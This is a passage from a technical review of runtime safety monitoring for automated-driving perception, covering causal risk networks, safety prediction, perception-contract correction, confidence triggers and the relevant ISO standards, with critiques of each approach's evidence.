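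Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built a broader version for a self-parking car. They started from a hazard, failing to detect an obstacle, and traced its possible causes to measurable attributes of the ODD, such as rain, fog, light, sun angle and speed. They linked these in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes feeding into it. The network also includes the spread from Monte Carlo dropout and measures of how well the training and test data cover the relevant scenes. During the drive, the software enters the current conditions and updates the confidence.

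The result can only be as accurate as the tables, which experts fill in at first and can later refine with data. The measure of data coverage is also weak, because it divides the number of relevant samples by the size of the dataset. A dataset with 100 rainy images out of 1,000 scores 0.1, and so does one with 200 out of 2,000, although the second contains twice as much evidence about rain.

Learning the limits of the ODD from simulated drives can produce contradictory rules. In the published example, two rules have the same limits on light, fog and sun angle. One places speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rain is no more than 1.84 centimetres an hour. Within those limits, a car doing 60 km/h in dry weather satisfies both rules, so developers have to check such rules before a fallback relies on them.

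Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the calculation in CARLA with changing weather. This showed that the software runs, but not whether its output is calibrated, because they did not compare the resulting confidence with how often the detector was right. The approach also can't respond to a cause outside its list, such as a person lying in the road on a bright, dry day, when every weather attribute is normal.

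### Predicting whether the vehicle will stay safe

A wrong label often does no harm, as when the classifier mistakes a post on the far pavement for a litter bin. Mao and colleagues therefore use a series of recent camera images to directly estimate the probability that the vehicle will still be safe a set number of frames later. One design makes this prediction in a single step, while another first forecasts the coming scenes and then classifies them as safe or unsafe.

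They tested both on the simulated racing car, the cart and pole, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. On the racing car, the best forecasting design beat every single-step design, but at 180 frames ahead the other three did worse than the best single-step one. Yes-or-no predictions were poor at long range. At 180 frames, the designs misclassified between 34% and 54% of the racing car's unsafe outcomes as safe.

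Probabilities worked better than yes-or-no answers once the researchers calibrated them. For one single-step design on the racing car, calibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.072 to 0.008 at 60 frames. The researchers then used conformal prediction to set an upper limit on the calibration error within each range of scores. The limits held about 96% of the time for both simulated systems and 98.5% for the physical car, above the 95% target.

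Those limits are too wide for the decisions a road vehicle has to make. They averaged 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart and 0.063 for the physical car. A predicted safety of 0.95 with a limit of 0.09 could mean anything from 0.86 to 1, but the threshold under the cost rule for a serious collision was 0.999. As with conformal prediction for class labels, the guarantee holds only on average, and only if new drives resemble the calibration drives.

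Software that predicts outcomes can in principle account for missed objects, because its training labels record a crash whether or not a detector drew a box around the object. But it has to learn from many crashes or near-crashes, and real driving datasets contain few. This is partly why Mao and colleagues used simulators and a small car. Labelling over 10,000 images for the small car took 5 to 10 hours.

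### Acting on the riskiest state that fits the observation

Another approach accepts that perception will be wrong and limits the damage. A perception contract specifies, for each true situation, the range of outputs that the perception software may give. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, run this in reverse. For an observation $y$, they find every state that could have produced it,

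$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$$

where $x$ is a possible true state and $M(x)$ the set of outputs the contract allows in that state. If the camera software reports a gap of 20 metres to the car ahead, and in rain the true gap could be anything from 14 to 23 metres, the controller acts as though it were 14.

Miao and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe if the controller is safe with perfect perception, the set always contains the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. They tested the method in CARLA on a car that had to keep its lane and follow another vehicle, with three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With ordinary camera software, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure.

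The correction made 33 of the 45 safe. On average, it lengthened the drive by only 2.8% compared with perfect perception, so the car was not just driving very slowly. In the other 12, the true state sometimes lay outside the calculated set. A neural network trained on about 5,000 examples produced the set, which contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data, but the proof requires it to do so every time.

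How well the correction worked depended heavily on the steering controller. In the published results, it rescued all 15 unsafe runs with the simplest controller, 12 of 15 with the second and 6 of 15 with the third. The camera software and weather were the same for each, so a developer can't verify the correction with one controller and assume it will work with another.

The condition about riskier states is also hard to meet in traffic. Hard braking is safe if the car ahead is 14 metres away and nobody is behind, but if a lorry is close behind, braking may be more dangerous than the gap in front. In that case, no single state is the riskiest for every action. The test also always included a car ahead. To cover missed objects, the contract would have to treat "nothing detected" as an observation too. In fog, that observation might be consistent with a vehicle 40 metres away, and the controller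 would have to drive as though one were there.

### The dispute over safety arguments

Aravantinos and Schlicht noted in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020) that researchers often cite safety as a reason to estimate uncertainty but seldom explain the connection. They asked which safety problems uncertainty estimation solves, how it relates to established safety engineering, and which new difficulties it creates.

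In some applications, a confidence threshold has a clear, measurable purpose. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) describes a factory in which a classifier inspects products and passes uncertain cases to a person. A suitable requirement there is to automate as much of the inspection as possible while ensuring that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant defective. The factory has two advantages that a road vehicle lacks: every product passes in front of the camera, so the system can't overlook one, and the inspector has time to look.

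The main objection to relying on confidence is that the score may not fail independently of the label it is supposed to check, since both come from the same network, images and training data. Suppose perception makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 situations and a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 errors. If the two fail independently, only one situation in a million has a dangerous error that goes undetected. But if a tenth of the dangerous errors come with high confidence, the rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Multiplying the two rates without testing for independence would then greatly overstate the vehicle's safety.

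In the *Centaur* tests, the best uncertainty measure caught 62.8% of the planner's failures. Even if the fallback had worked every time, the monitor would have reduced failures only by a factor of 2.7. That reduction is worthwhile, but too small to make an unreliable planner fail only once in a billion decisions.

Burton and Herd (2023) describe "significant debate" over whether developers can make a convincing safety argument for machine learning, and the question is still open. Developers can make the strongest case for confidence triggers by claiming a reduction in risk only for the kinds of error that the trigger has been shown to catch, such as errors on blurred or ambiguous images, and relying on other checks for missed objects and confident errors.

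### Runtime monitoring in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization apply to such claims. ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality) covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise a trailer. Manufacturers have to identify the conditions that can trigger such a failure, reduce the risk, test known and unknown scenarios, and keep looking for new hazards once the vehicles are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI system, an assurance argument that they are met, and safety measures during operation.

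Monitoring after sale collects evidence from many vehicles over months and leads to a software change or a recall, while a runtime monitor has to react within a few frames. A manufacturer can choose a confidence trigger as one of its runtime measures. Neither document prescribes a confidence threshold, so the manufacturer has to justify the threshold and the response it triggers with its own evidence.

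### Evidence for a confidence trigger

Anyone who claims that a trigger is reliable should specify which dangerous errors it covers, how early it responds and how many false alarms it raises under the same conditions. An alarm 12 metres from a stop sign counts as a miss if the car needs 25 metres to stop.

Testing the trigger requires a sample of dangerous errors, which are much rarer than frames. By the rule of three, to claim that the trigger misses fewer than 1% of these errors, a developer must show that it caught all of about 300 independent ones. If the vehicle makes one such error every 10,000 kilometres, collecting 300 takes 3 million kilometres. Separate claims for dry roads, rain, fog, snow and darkness require about 300 errors each. Simulated drives can supply many of them, but the developer must show that the simulated errors resemble real ones in their confidence scores as well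 as their causes.

To find objects that the detector missed in a frame, developers need information beyond its output for that frame. Later frames reveal some of these misses. If the detector recognises a sign at 8 metres, the sign was also there at 25 metres, so software can go back and mark the earlier frames as misses. For objects that the detector never recognised, developers need data from a different sensor or a human review of the recordings.

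The evidence also may not hold for a new version of the network, which can assign different scores to the same images even if its accuracy has improved. Before releasing it, developers have to replay the recorded errors and check that the trigger still catches them. They also need new drives, because the new version may make errors that the old recordings don't contain.
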